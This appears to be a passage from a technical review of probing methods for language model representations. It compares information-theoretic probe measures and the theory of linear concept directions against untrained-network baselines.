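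If no two sentences share a state, the sentence is a function of the state, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). Combined with I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), this makes the two quantities equal. The argument doesn't depend on training. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues note in *Conditional probing* (2021) that a code giving each sentence its own integer would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's states do.

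The argument also applies to facts about the world. The text "The capital of France is" determines the answer, so an untrained network's state holds all the information needed to identify "Paris" as the answer, provided the observer knows the capital of France.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because a weaker one underestimates the mutual information. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it. A perfect probe would measure how far sentences determine their labels, which is a fact about language. But Pimentel and colleagues concede that probing might be about how easily information can be extracted, and they urge others to define ease of extraction precisely.

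### Do transformers keep every sentence apart?

The argument depends on distinct sentences having distinct states, which Pimentel and colleagues assumed. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that they do for GPT-style transformers. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, any two different prompts have different final hidden states at their last token with probability one. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

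The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the network's weights. The network's components (softmax, GELU, normalization with a small constant) are real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them near every point, so the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore need only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states, and they construct one, for example by pointing an attention head at the first token where the prompts differ. They also show that a gradient step cannot concentrate the distribution of possible weights on the thin set, so the probability stays zero during training.

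The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, or account for rounding in computer arithmetic. It concerns the final layer, but the state after layer 12 is the output of a shorter transformer, so the same reasoning should apply there.

The theorem gives no minimum distance between the states that different inputs produce. Random attention in an untrained network is close to an even average, so reordering a sentence may barely change the last token's state.

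Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in pretrained models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They set the collision threshold at one millionth, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. Their method needs the states at every position of a layer, so it does not show that anyone can recover a prompt from the last state alone.

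Training cannot add information about the input, only make some of it easier to extract. A probe without limits would do equally well on a trained network and an untrained one.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for maps that match parts of a hidden state to the variables of an algorithm, so that swapping a part between two inputs changes the output as it would in the algorithm. With powerful nonlinear maps, they reached 100 percent accuracy on randomly initialized language models, even though those models cannot do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". As training progressed, simpler maps sufficed, so a useful baseline has to measure how simple the map can be.

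### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easy labels are to extract from hidden states by how much the hidden states help compress them. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

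Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so in the online code the two train identical probes on the labels already sent. With K possible labels, the first t₁ cost log₂K bits each. Alice and Bob then fit a probe to those, use it to send the labels up to number t₂, refit on all t₂, and continue until they reach the last label, number t_S. The total is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their hidden states),

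where p_i is the probe fitted to the first t_i examples. Here is a made-up case with 16 sentences and two labels, singular and plural. Each cell gives the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label, then the cost of the block in bits.

| Labels sent | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe yet, 2.00 | no probe yet, 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.50, 2.00 |
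| 5–8 | 0.90, 0.61 | 0.60, 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 0.95, 0.59 | 0.95, 0.59 |
| Total | 3.84 | 7.54 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. The two probes are equally good by the last block, so comparing them only there would show no difference. The untrained network's code is still almost twice as long, because its probe needed more examples. The online code thus includes in one score the effect of probe sample size that Zhang and Bowman found by shrinking their training set.

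Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends both the probe's weights and the labels, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision.

Their first experiment repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths here and below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Code, real tags | Code, control task |
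|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on random control labels than on real tags. Embeddings contain no context, so they cannot determine the tag of an ambiguous word, whereas a control label depends only on the word. However, the control labels take 1.7 times as many bits to encode as the real tags, because a probe has to learn them almost word by word. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

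In their second experiment, Voita and Titov used nonlinear probes on seven tasks to compare ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random matrices in the layers above. The table shows results for five of the tasks at the first layer above the embeddings.

| Task | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, trained | Code, embeddings only | Code, random | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
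| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency label | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Semantic role | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

On part of speech, the trained and random networks differ by only 2.1 points in accuracy, but the random network's code is 53 percent longer. Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the trained network at least twice as much as the random one. That holds for their compression ratio, which is the length of a code without a probe divided by the length of the actual code, and so rises steeply as codes get short. Relative to the embeddings, the random layer saves 62 percent as many bits as the trained layer on part of speech and 68 percent as many on dependency labels, but only 12 percent as many on phrase types.

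Under the variational code, the random layer's share of the saving on phrase types is 53 percent. Voita and Titov describe the two codes as agreeing, and the trained layer is better under both, but the codes give very different estimates of how much of the benefit needs training.

### Usable information

Description length mixes two kinds of difficulty, the complexity of the best probe and the number of examples needed to find it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, isolate the first. They replace the all-powerful observer with one who must choose a predictor from a fixed family V, and define

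H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(T | R) over the predictors f in V

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

V-information, written I_V, measures how much a model's hidden state helps a family of predictors V predict a label T. It is H_V(T), the lowest expected log loss that predictors in V can reach without the state, minus the lowest they can reach with it. If V contains every function, I_V is the mutual information between the state and the label. If V contains linear regressions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, I_V is proportional to R² times the variance of the label. For linear classifiers, I_V is in practice the entropy of the labels minus the held-out loss of a well-fitted linear probe.

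When the family of predictors is restricted, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. Another example is the reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", which a classifier that scores each word separately could not classify correctly. If the four reviews are equally common, their words have 1 bit of mutual information with the sentiment. Adding a feature that marks "not bad" leaves this unchanged, but raises the information a linear classifier can use from 0 to 1 bit.

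Usable information ignores how many examples the probe needs, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. As a result, it overrates untrained networks. If an untrained network's states let a linear probe memorize the tags of a thousand words, the memorized tags count in full, and so does a faint trace of word order that a probe could detect only with enormous weights. The online code uses many bits for both.

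### Conditioning on a baseline

Researchers usually compare a representation with a baseline, such as the word's embedding, by subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's. Hewitt and colleagues show that this can mislead. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only when the word alone does not determine it. Because most words are unambiguous, this representation would score below the embedding, and the difference would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the embedding lacks.

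Their alternative, conditional probing, fits one probe to the baseline joined to the hidden state and another to the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between the two scores estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R),

the usable information that the state adds to the baseline. The state loses nothing for having discarded what the baseline already provides.

Word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer than from its first, which affects comparisons between the two. With linear probes and coarse part-of-speech tags, subtracting the embeddings' score gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on the embeddings instead gives 0.22 and 0.20, so about half the apparent decline came from information in the embeddings becoming harder to extract. For the relation between a word and its head, the second layer still scores lower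 after conditioning, at 0.87 bits against 1.00 for the first. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings lasts into deeper layers than subtraction suggests.

Hewitt and colleagues condition only on embeddings, but the baseline B could also be the untrained network's state at the same layer. The result would then measure what training made newly readable, even if training also made other information harder to read.

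### Control functions and control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, the control function. A control task keeps the hidden states and replaces the labels, while a control function c keeps the labels and replaces the states. Its score is the gain,

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

In their experiments, c reduces each state to its word and looks up a context-free vector for that word, such as a pretrained fastText embedding. With perfect probes, G is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the label, and it is never negative.

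When Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT for parts of speech, the estimated information gain was negative for six of eleven languages. It was −0.13 bits for Turkish and +0.16 bits for English, where the uncertainty about tags was 3.61 bits. For dependency labels, the estimated gain was positive in every language and reached 12 percent of the label entropy in English. They attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. So the estimates partly reflected how easy the information was to extract, even with powerful probes that were each chosen from 50 trained models.

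An untrained network also fits this definition. If trained states identify their sentences, then the untrained network's state is a function of the trained one, and because the untrained network is also injective, the true gain over it is exactly zero. Any measured gap then comes entirely from ease of extraction and imperfect probes.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, claim that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. They measure selectivity in loss instead of accuracy. A probe's average loss on the real labels is H(T) − I(T; R) + D, where D is the excess caused by the probe's imperfections. For control labels C it is H(C) − I(C; R) + D_C. Subtracting gives

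control loss − real loss = H(C) − H(T) − I(C; R) + I(T; R) + D_C − D.

Zhu and Rudzicz treat the control labels as independent of the hidden states, so the mutual information between them, I(C; R), is zero. Selectivity then estimates I(T; R), the mutual information between the task labels and the hidden states, with an error of the same form as the error in Pimentel's gain.

The independence assumption fails for Hewitt and Liang's control task. The labels are independent of the states before anyone draws them, but the training and test sets share a single draw. Once the draw is fixed, the state identifies the word and the word determines the label, so I(C; R) equals H(C), the largest value it can have. The right-hand side becomes

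D_C − D − H(T | R).

Selectivity does not contain the mutual information, and with perfect probes it would be zero or negative. H(T | R) is the same for every injective network, so selectivity differs between these networks only through D_C − D, which is how much harder arbitrary labels are for the probe to learn than real ones. Selectivity therefore measures ease of extraction, as Hewitt and Liang used it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the independence assumption, after its probe reached 74.5 percent on a part-of-speech control task, far above what independence would allow.

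Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments do not support the equivalence of selectivity and gain. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings. They call this strong agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of each criterion correlate about as weakly with each other. A more natural reading is that all of these rankings are unstable.

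### What a linear probe family assumes

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V, the set of allowed probes, as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. For linear probes, the hypothesis is that the log-odds of a label are a weighted sum of the state's entries, with the same weights in every sentence. If the weights can be any size, an invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the usable information unchanged. Usable information therefore cannot show whether a property dominates the state or is stored at a thousandth of that scale.

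*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing a probe family with the same form as the component that reads the state, so that the probe measures what that component could extract. A linear probe has the same form as the readout, so it is the natural choice at the last layer. After layer 12, an attention step and a feed-forward step read the state, and neither is simply linear.

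An attention head multiplies two states by matrices and takes the dot product of the results, so its score is linear in each state separately but not in both together. Pimentel and colleagues trained a probe of this form to reconstruct the dependency trees of English sentences, which hold about 31.2 bits on average. It recovered 28.0 bits from BERT's seventh layer, and far less from an untrained network of the same architecture. A version restricted to symmetric scores recovered only 23 bits from the best layer, so a poorly chosen type of probe can miss much of the information. But none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees, so the heads may not extract all the syntactic information they could.

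A feed-forward step also begins with a matrix, so each of its units can detect a property that lies along a direction. Together, the units can compute any linear function of the state, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, as well as nonlinear functions. With suitable weights, the next layer can therefore use everything a linear probe can read and more, such as the disc colours in Othello that only a nonlinear probe recovered. How easily a linear probe can read a property is too narrow a measure of whether the rest of the network could use it.

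Testing a claim about linear structure requires linear probes at every layer. Voita and Titov used nonlinear probes to find gaps between trained and random networks, so their results show that training made grammar easier to extract, but not that it made the representation of grammar more linear. Testing that would require measuring online code length with a linear probe on both networks at each layer.

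## What the softmax log-odds account predicts, and its value before training

Probe accuracy, selectivity and code length all measure how well a classifier can recover a label from a hidden state. The theory that traces linear structure to the softmax instead predicts that difference vectors for the same concept point in the same direction. In an untrained network, probe accuracy can be high while difference vectors point in unrelated directions, so each quantity needs its own baseline.

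### Words as combinations of concepts

Jiang and colleagues describe each possible next word by m yes-or-no concepts. With two concepts, royal and male, there are four words: "king" is (1, 1), "queen" (1, 0), "man" (0, 1) and "woman" (0, 0). Each word has its own combination, so the word determines its concepts. The concepts can depend on each other, and a graph records which ones do so directly.

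A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royal but not male, so Jiang and colleagues write it as (1, ⋄), where ⋄ means unknown. They assume only the fixed concepts matter for the next word, so two contexts that fix the same concepts to the same values give every word the same probability. With m concepts, there are at most 3^m distinct contexts d and 2^m words c.

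The model predicts the word with a softmax,

p̂(c | d) = exp(f(d)·g(c)) / Z(d),

where f(d) stands for the last hidden state and g(c) is the word's readout vector. Both f and g are lookup tables. Training can move the vector of each context and each word separately, and no layers compute f(d) from the words of the context.

Linear encoding requires parallel difference vectors. It can hold in the readout, for word pairs such as king and queen, and in the hidden states, for pairs of contexts such as one that calls for a royal man and one that calls for a royal woman. Jiang and colleagues call the representation matched if the readout and the hidden states share the same direction.

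### Equal log-odds give parallel differences

Suppose that 60 percent of the people in a body of text are male, whether or not they are royal. After a context that leaves the gender open, a well-trained model should then favour "king" over "queen" by 60 to 40, and "man" over "woman" by the same odds. The log-odds are ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Since the log-odds of two words are the dot product of the hidden state with their difference vector,

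f(d)·(g(king) − g(queen)) = f(d)·(g(man) − g(woman)) = 0.41

for every context d that leaves the gender open. Two vectors that have the same dot product with each of these states also have the same dot product with any weighted sum of them. Their projections onto the space that the states span must therefore be equal.

Jiang and colleagues use this argument to prove their first theorem. If a concept's learned log-odds are the same constant in every context that does not determine the concept's value, then the projected difference vectors are parallel. This condition holds when the concepts are independent and the model has learned the probabilities exactly.

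The projection removes whatever affects predictions only in the gender-fixing contexts. Jiang and colleagues drop those contexts because they make one word of each pair impossible, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. But gender matters most in those contexts. If male and female words are equally common, the constant is zero, so both projections are zero vectors and the theorem doesn't predict a direction. The assumption also covers words that the context rules out. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the true probabilities of "man" and "woman" are both zero, so the model cannot learn from the data the 60-to-40 ratio that the theorem requires.

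When a concept depends directly on k others, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2^k dimensions. With one such dependency, this subspace can be a plane, so the proof allows two of the differences to be at right angles.

### What gradient descent adds

For the contexts that do fix the gender, Jiang and colleagues look at how training proceeds. Let f₁ be the state for a context that only says the next word is male, and f₀ the state for one that only says it is female. The model should make "queen" impossible after the first and "king" impossible after the second. With v for g(king) − g(queen), they reduce the training loss for this pair to

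exp(−f₁·v) + exp(f₀·v).

The loss approaches zero only as f₁·v goes to infinity and f₀·v goes to minus infinity, so v must grow without limit. This is a classification problem with two data points, and the problem for man − woman is the same.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent on a loss of this kind turns v towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, wherever v starts. If the states stay fixed, all difference vectors for the concept therefore become parallel in the limit of endless training. Soudry and colleagues also found that the direction converges far more slowly than the loss falls.

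In practice the states learn too. The simplest case has one vector u for the contexts, one vector v for the readout and the loss L = exp(−u·v). Each step with learning rate η adds a little of each vector to the other:

u ← u + ηL·v and v ← v + ηL·u.

The sum u + v grows by a factor of 1 + ηL, while the difference u − v shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηL. Both vectors turn towards their initial sum, and their cosine similarity rises to 1.

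Jiang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for f₁, f₀ and any number of readout differences. If all these vectors start perpendicular to one another, and vectors of the same kind start with equal lengths, the readout differences become parallel to each other and to f₁ − f₀. The final direction is arbitrary because it depends on the random starting vectors, and training only makes many word pairs share it.

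Probes take hidden states as input, but the theorem only aligns the readout differences with the difference between one pair of these states, f₁ and f₀. It does not show that differences between other pairs, such as the states for royal men and royal women, are parallel. The evidence for that part of the claim comes from experiments.

### Simulations and LLaMA-2

In the simulations, Jiang and colleagues drew random dependencies among three to seven concepts and sampled combinations from them. They hid a random subset of the concepts in each sample and trained f and g to predict the full combination. The vectors had as many entries as there were concepts. The table gives the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept after training.

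| Concepts | Between readout differences | Between state differences | Between readout and state differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The cosines rose rapidly as the loss fell. Because the dependencies were random, the concepts generally did not meet the log-odds condition, so Jiang and colleagues sought an explanation in gradient descent. With a different optimizer, Adam, the average cosines were between 0.91 and 0.996.

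The result for states was less robust than the result for the readout. With ten concepts and a limited set of contexts, every average stayed above 0.91. But when some combinations of concepts also had no word, the average for the states fell to 0.777 with ten concepts and 0.551 with twelve, while the readout averages were 0.951 and 0.896. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger problems needed more training or that the missing words introduced new zero probabilities. Real vocabularies also lack words for many combinations of concepts, so the lower values are probably the better guide to hidden states.

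They then examined the trained model LLaMA-2 using 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, each with a list of word pairs such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress". Readout differences for the same concept were noticeably aligned, while those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the states with the readout. They took pairs of sentences such as "The table won't fit through the doorway because it is too wide" and the same sentence with "narrow". For each pair, they compared the difference between the contexts' representations with the difference between the two words' vectors. The average cosine was 0.042 when the contexts and words matched and 0.011 when they did not. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B have a typical cosine of about 0.016.

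The match is therefore above chance but far below the 0.97 in the simulations. To explain the gap, Jiang and colleagues point to the complexity of natural language and to concepts that need more than one dimension. The best match between a sentence pair and one of the 27 concepts, with a cosine of 0.311, linked a pair ending in "woman" and "baby" to the concept of male and female.

### Models that make the same predictions

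The training objective depends only on the next-token probabilities, and many different sets of vectors produce the same probabilities. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, ask which linear properties all models with the same probabilities must share. They try to explain why linear structure appears in so many models, whereas Jiang and colleagues try to explain its origin.

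Suppose two models have states f and f̃ of the same size, and that in each model the states span the whole space and so do the readout differences. If the two models give identical probabilities after every text, then f(x) = M f̃(x) for one invertible matrix M, and the first model's readout differences equal the second's multiplied by the inverse transpose of M. Marconato and colleagues extend this earlier result to models of different sizes whose vectors do not span the space. The matrix then relates only the components that affect the predictions, and the other components can differ arbitrarily.

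They also state exactly when two readout differences are parallel. Within the part of the space that affects the predictions, king − queen is parallel to man − woman if and only if

log [ p(king | x) / p(queen | x) ] = β · log [ p(man | x) / p(woman | x) ]

for every text x, with the same nonzero number β throughout. Whether differences are parallel in this sense is therefore a fact about the model's predictions. All models with the same predictions share it, or none do.

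The equation also explains why good language models should not have perfectly parallel differences. After "In chess, the most powerful piece is the", a good model gives "queen" a much higher probability than "king", but it should not give "woman" a similar advantage over "man". No single β fits both this text and a sentence about a royal family, so the queen–king and woman–man differences cannot be exactly parallel. The moderate cosines in LLaMA-2 may result partly from accurate prediction.

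The theorem that a property holds in either all or none of the equivalent models applies to models with the same output probabilities. Training changes those probabilities, so the theorem does not determine whether a linear property of a trained network is also present in its step-0 checkpoint.

The equation for β applies to the untrained model on its own. Before training, the readout vectors of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are independent random vectors, so the log-odds of the first pair have no consistent relation to those of the second. The softmax turns a regularity in the probabilities into parallel vectors, but the untrained model's probabilities have no such regularity.

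Marconato and colleagues also define linear probing differently from the studies in the earlier sections. An ordinary probe predicts labels that come from people or a corpus. Their probe reads a state and has to reproduce the model's own answer to a question added to the text, such as whether the text is in English. At step 0, an ordinary probe may well learn to recognize English words from random vectors, but the untrained model's "yes" or "no" has nothing to do with the language of the text.

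### Difference vectors before training

Before training, word vectors are random and independent. If two word pairs have no word in common, such as king − queen and man − woman, the expected cosine between their difference vectors is therefore zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions. Jiang and colleagues assume in their theorem that the vectors start out perpendicular, and they note that high-dimensional Gaussian vectors approximately satisfy this condition.

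Averaging over many word pairs makes the baseline much more precise. Fifty pairs for one concept give 1,225 cosines, whose average in a random table would differ from zero by only about 0.001. An average of 0.1 in the trained model would therefore be overwhelming evidence that training had some effect, even though the alignment would be weak.

A probe can memorize the genders of its training words from their random vectors, so it can reach nearly perfect accuracy for gender on an untrained network even though the average cosine between gender differences is zero. High probe accuracy is therefore not evidence against Jiang and colleagues' theory at step 0 or confirmation of it after training.

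In the ideal version of their model, good probe scores follow from parallel differences. If every concept has its own direction and these directions are linearly independent, some weight vector is perpendicular to all of them except one, and a probe with those weights identifies that concept perfectly. The probe would also classify words outside its training set, and the theory's prediction about probing differs from the untrained baseline only on those words.

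Cosines between individual words are a poor test of the theory, because trained embeddings can look random and still contain such directions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that the cosines between token embeddings in many trained models cluster tightly around zero, much as they do at initialization, with a slight shift and a longer tail towards positive values. If each word vector is a random part of length 1 plus or minus a gender part of length 0.3, the cosine between "king" and "man" is about 0.08, but the cosine between king − queen and man − woman is about 0.15, because subtraction doubles the gender part.

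#### Pairs that share a word

The baseline is not zero if the word pairs overlap. One of the 27 concepts in the LLaMA-2 tests links things to their colours, with "ant" and "black" as an example. If the list also contained "crow" and "black", the two differences would both contain the vector for "black". With random vectors of equal length, their cosine would be 0.5:

(ant − black)·(crow − black) / (√2 · √2) ≈ 1/2.

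Word pieces can have the same effect. If a tokenizer makes "ed" a separate token in "walked" and "jumped", and a researcher takes the vector at each word's last token, the past-tense differences are ed − walk and ed − jump. Their cosine is again about 0.5 at initialization, before the network has learned anything about tense. Researchers who study grammatical endings need to remove such pairs or measure the cosine in the untrained network.

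#### One pair in many contexts

Many studies change one word in many sentences, rather than comparing different word pairs, and test whether the hidden state always moves in the same direction. This test gives a high cosine in an untrained transformer. The estimates below are derived from the properties of random attention, and none of the studies discussed here measured them.

Take "The king sat" and "The queen sat", and compare the states at "sat" after one attention step. Random attention gives each of the m tokens so far a weight close to 1/m and multiplies its vector by a random matrix W. Both states contain the embedding of "sat", and both contain the same contribution from "The". Subtracting them leaves

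(1/m) · W(e_king − e_queen),

where e_king and e_queen are the input embeddings. In another sentence with the same swap, m may change, but W and the two embeddings do not. The difference has another length and the same direction.

With perfectly even attention, the cosine is exactly 1. Under Chi and colleagues' settings, the attention weights vary by about 9 percent, which lowers the cosine to roughly 1/(1 + 0.09²), or 0.99. The difference is also smaller in longer sentences, but its size doesn't affect the cosine.

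At the position of the swapped word, the difference also contains e_king − e_queen, through the residual stream. The relative sizes of this part and the attention part depend on the word's position in the sentence. Under the same settings, W makes a vector about 15 times longer, so if the word is fifth in one sentence and twentieth in another, the cosine between the two differences is about 0.83.

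The feed-forward steps lower these values further. A ReLU unit passes on a small change only if it is active. Two unrelated contexts activate different random halves of the units, so about half of the units active in one context are also active in the other, and the changes that pass through the units have a cosine of about 0.5. The expected cosine for the whole state therefore lies between 0.5 and 1 after one layer and probably falls with depth. But states in an untrained network tend to resemble each other, so their active units overlap more than this estimate assumes.

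A high cosine in this design shows that the network treats the swap of "king" for "queen" consistently. It would show that the two words differ along a direction for gender only if the same direction also appeared for "man" and "woman".

### Which comparisons can test the theory

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) applies the more demanding design to hidden states. It runs each word through a model, takes the last token's state at a chosen layer, and compares the difference vectors of every two word pairs in a relation, such as Athens − Greece and Beijing − China. A short prefix, the same for every word in a task, reduces ambiguity. In an untrained network, the prefix contributes equally to every state and cancels in the subtraction, so the expected cosine remains zero if the pairs share no tokens.

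*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the single-swap design. It studies steering vectors, which researchers compute by averaging difference vectors and add to a model's states to change its behaviour. The two prompts in each pair given to Llama-2-7B-Chat differed only in the final answer, which matched a certain behaviour in one prompt but not in the other. For most datasets, averages over 100 pairs at the thirteenth layer had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with an average over 500 pairs.

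If the matching answer were always the same word, such as "Yes", an untrained network would also produce a stable average. Having "Yes" and "No" match the behaviour equally often would cancel this contribution.

The average difference can also be stable when the individual differences are far from parallel. Suppose all differences have the same length and any two have a cosine of 0.05. Averaging preserves the part they share and shrinks the rest, so the average of 100 differences has a cosine of 0.90 with the average of another 500. Researchers should therefore report the cosines between individual differences along with the stability of the average.

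Comparing a change in the hidden state with a readout difference requires checking whether the model uses the same matrix for the input embeddings and the readout, as GPT-2 does. In an untrained model with a shared matrix, the change in the hidden state at a swapped word contains the exact readout difference. After one attention step under the settings above, the cosine between the change and the readout difference would be about 0.31 at the fifth token and 0.79 at the twentieth. Jiang and colleagues used LLaMA-2, which has separate matrices, so the expected cosine before training is zero for their experiments.

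| Comparison | Expected cosine in an untrained network | What a high trained value would show |
|---|---|---|
| king − queen with man − woman, in the embeddings, readout or hidden states | About 0 | A direction that several word pairs share |
| ant − black with crow − black | About 0.5 | Little, unless it is well above 0.5 |
| walked − walk with jumped − jump, where "ed" is a separate token | About 0.5 | Little, unless it is well above 0.5 |
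| king − queen in one sentence with king − queen in another, at a later token | About 0.99 after one attention step, lower after feed-forward steps | That the network treats one swap consistently |
| State difference with readout difference, separate matrices | About 0 | That the states and the readout share a direction |
| State difference with readout difference at the swapped word, shared matrix | Well above 0 in early layers | Little without the untrained value |

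A trained network also needs its own control. Its hidden states and readout vectors usually vary much more along some directions than others, so even unrelated differences can have large positive or negative cosines. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) compares concept pairs with 1,000 random token pairs from the same vocabulary, which shows how unusual the concept pairs are for that model. The sign of the cosines also matters, because the average absolute cosine is above zero even for random vectors, at about 0.0125 in 4,096 dimensions.

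The training loss leaves the choice of coordinates open, and that choice can also change a cosine. Stretching the states along one axis keeps exactly parallel vectors parallel but can change a cosine of 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.6. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Xiong (2026) uses the same freedom in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* to put contexts and words into one space.

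Xiong's experiments show how easy it is to confuse the two meanings of "linear". He assigned attributes such as "can fly" to objects from the WordNet dictionary, then looked for a direction and threshold that separated objects with an attribute from those without. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 70 and 83 percent, compared with 45 to 50 percent for a random baseline.

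These scores measure linear decodability, although Xiong interprets the directions through the linear representation hypothesis. He does not describe the random baseline as an untrained network. An untrained network might do better than chance because names such as "Boston terrier" and "Airedale terrier" share a word, and a classifier could learn from the random vector for "terrier" that the object has fur. Testing the theory of Jiang and colleagues on this data would require comparing the difference vectors of object pairs that differ in only one attribute.

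### From the last layer to the middle of the network

Even a perfect match at the output would not show that the account holds in the middle layers, because extending the theorems by Jiang and colleagues and by Marconato and colleagues to layer 12 of a 24-layer network requires several further premises.

One assumption of the softmax log-odds account is that a transformer can learn its states as freely as a lookup table. In the theory, f(d) can change for one context without affecting the others, but a gradient step in a transformer changes shared weights and so moves the states of all contexts at once. The simulations of Jiang and colleagues support their claim that the architecture does not matter, but only for lookup tables.

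The starting condition of Jiang and colleagues' alignment theorem is also less plausible for a transformer. Random lookup vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the feed-forward layers of an untrained transformer push its final states towards one shared direction. Jiang and colleagues believe the condition is unnecessary, but their evidence again comes from the simulations.

The theory also assumes that the concept helps to predict the next token, since it defines a concept as a property that distinguishes possible next words. Many probing studies test properties of the current word or of the whole sentence, such as part of speech or position in a syntax tree. These properties can affect what comes next, but to the extent that a property does not, the theory gives no reason for it to be linear.

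The most demanding premise concerns the layers between the middle and the output. At the last layer, the log-odds of "are" over "is" change at the same rate along w_are − w_is for every sentence. At layer 12, a small change in the state has to pass through twelve more layers before it reaches the readout. If J(x) is the matrix that describes how the last state responds to small changes at layer 12 for the text x, the log-odds respond along

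J(x)ᵀ(w_are − w_is).

Because the later layers are nonlinear, J(x) depends on the text. The softmax argument applies at layer 12 only if J(x) points in nearly the same direction for all texts, and neither set of theorems shows that it does.

A network can also predict perfectly without linear structure in its middle layers. Suppose layer 12 stores two numbers, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they are equal. A linear probe cannot read this from a and b, for the same reason that it cannot classify the four reviews with "not". The next feed-forward step can compute the answer and write it along a single direction, which the readout can use. The output probabilities would be identical to those of a network that already had the direction at layer 12.

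The main counterargument is that the residual stream carries what layer 12 writes through to the readout. Saurez and colleagues also rely on the residual stream, but they attribute linearity to the architecture rather than the loss. If linearity spread backward from the readout, we would expect it to be strongest near the final layers, but the studies that Lee and colleagues collect find it strongest in the middle layers.

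Marconato and colleagues' theory allows models to distort the parts of their vectors that do not affect predictions, yet published plots often show clear parallel lines in the full space. They suggest that representation size, the training algorithm or the architecture might also favour models without such distortions.

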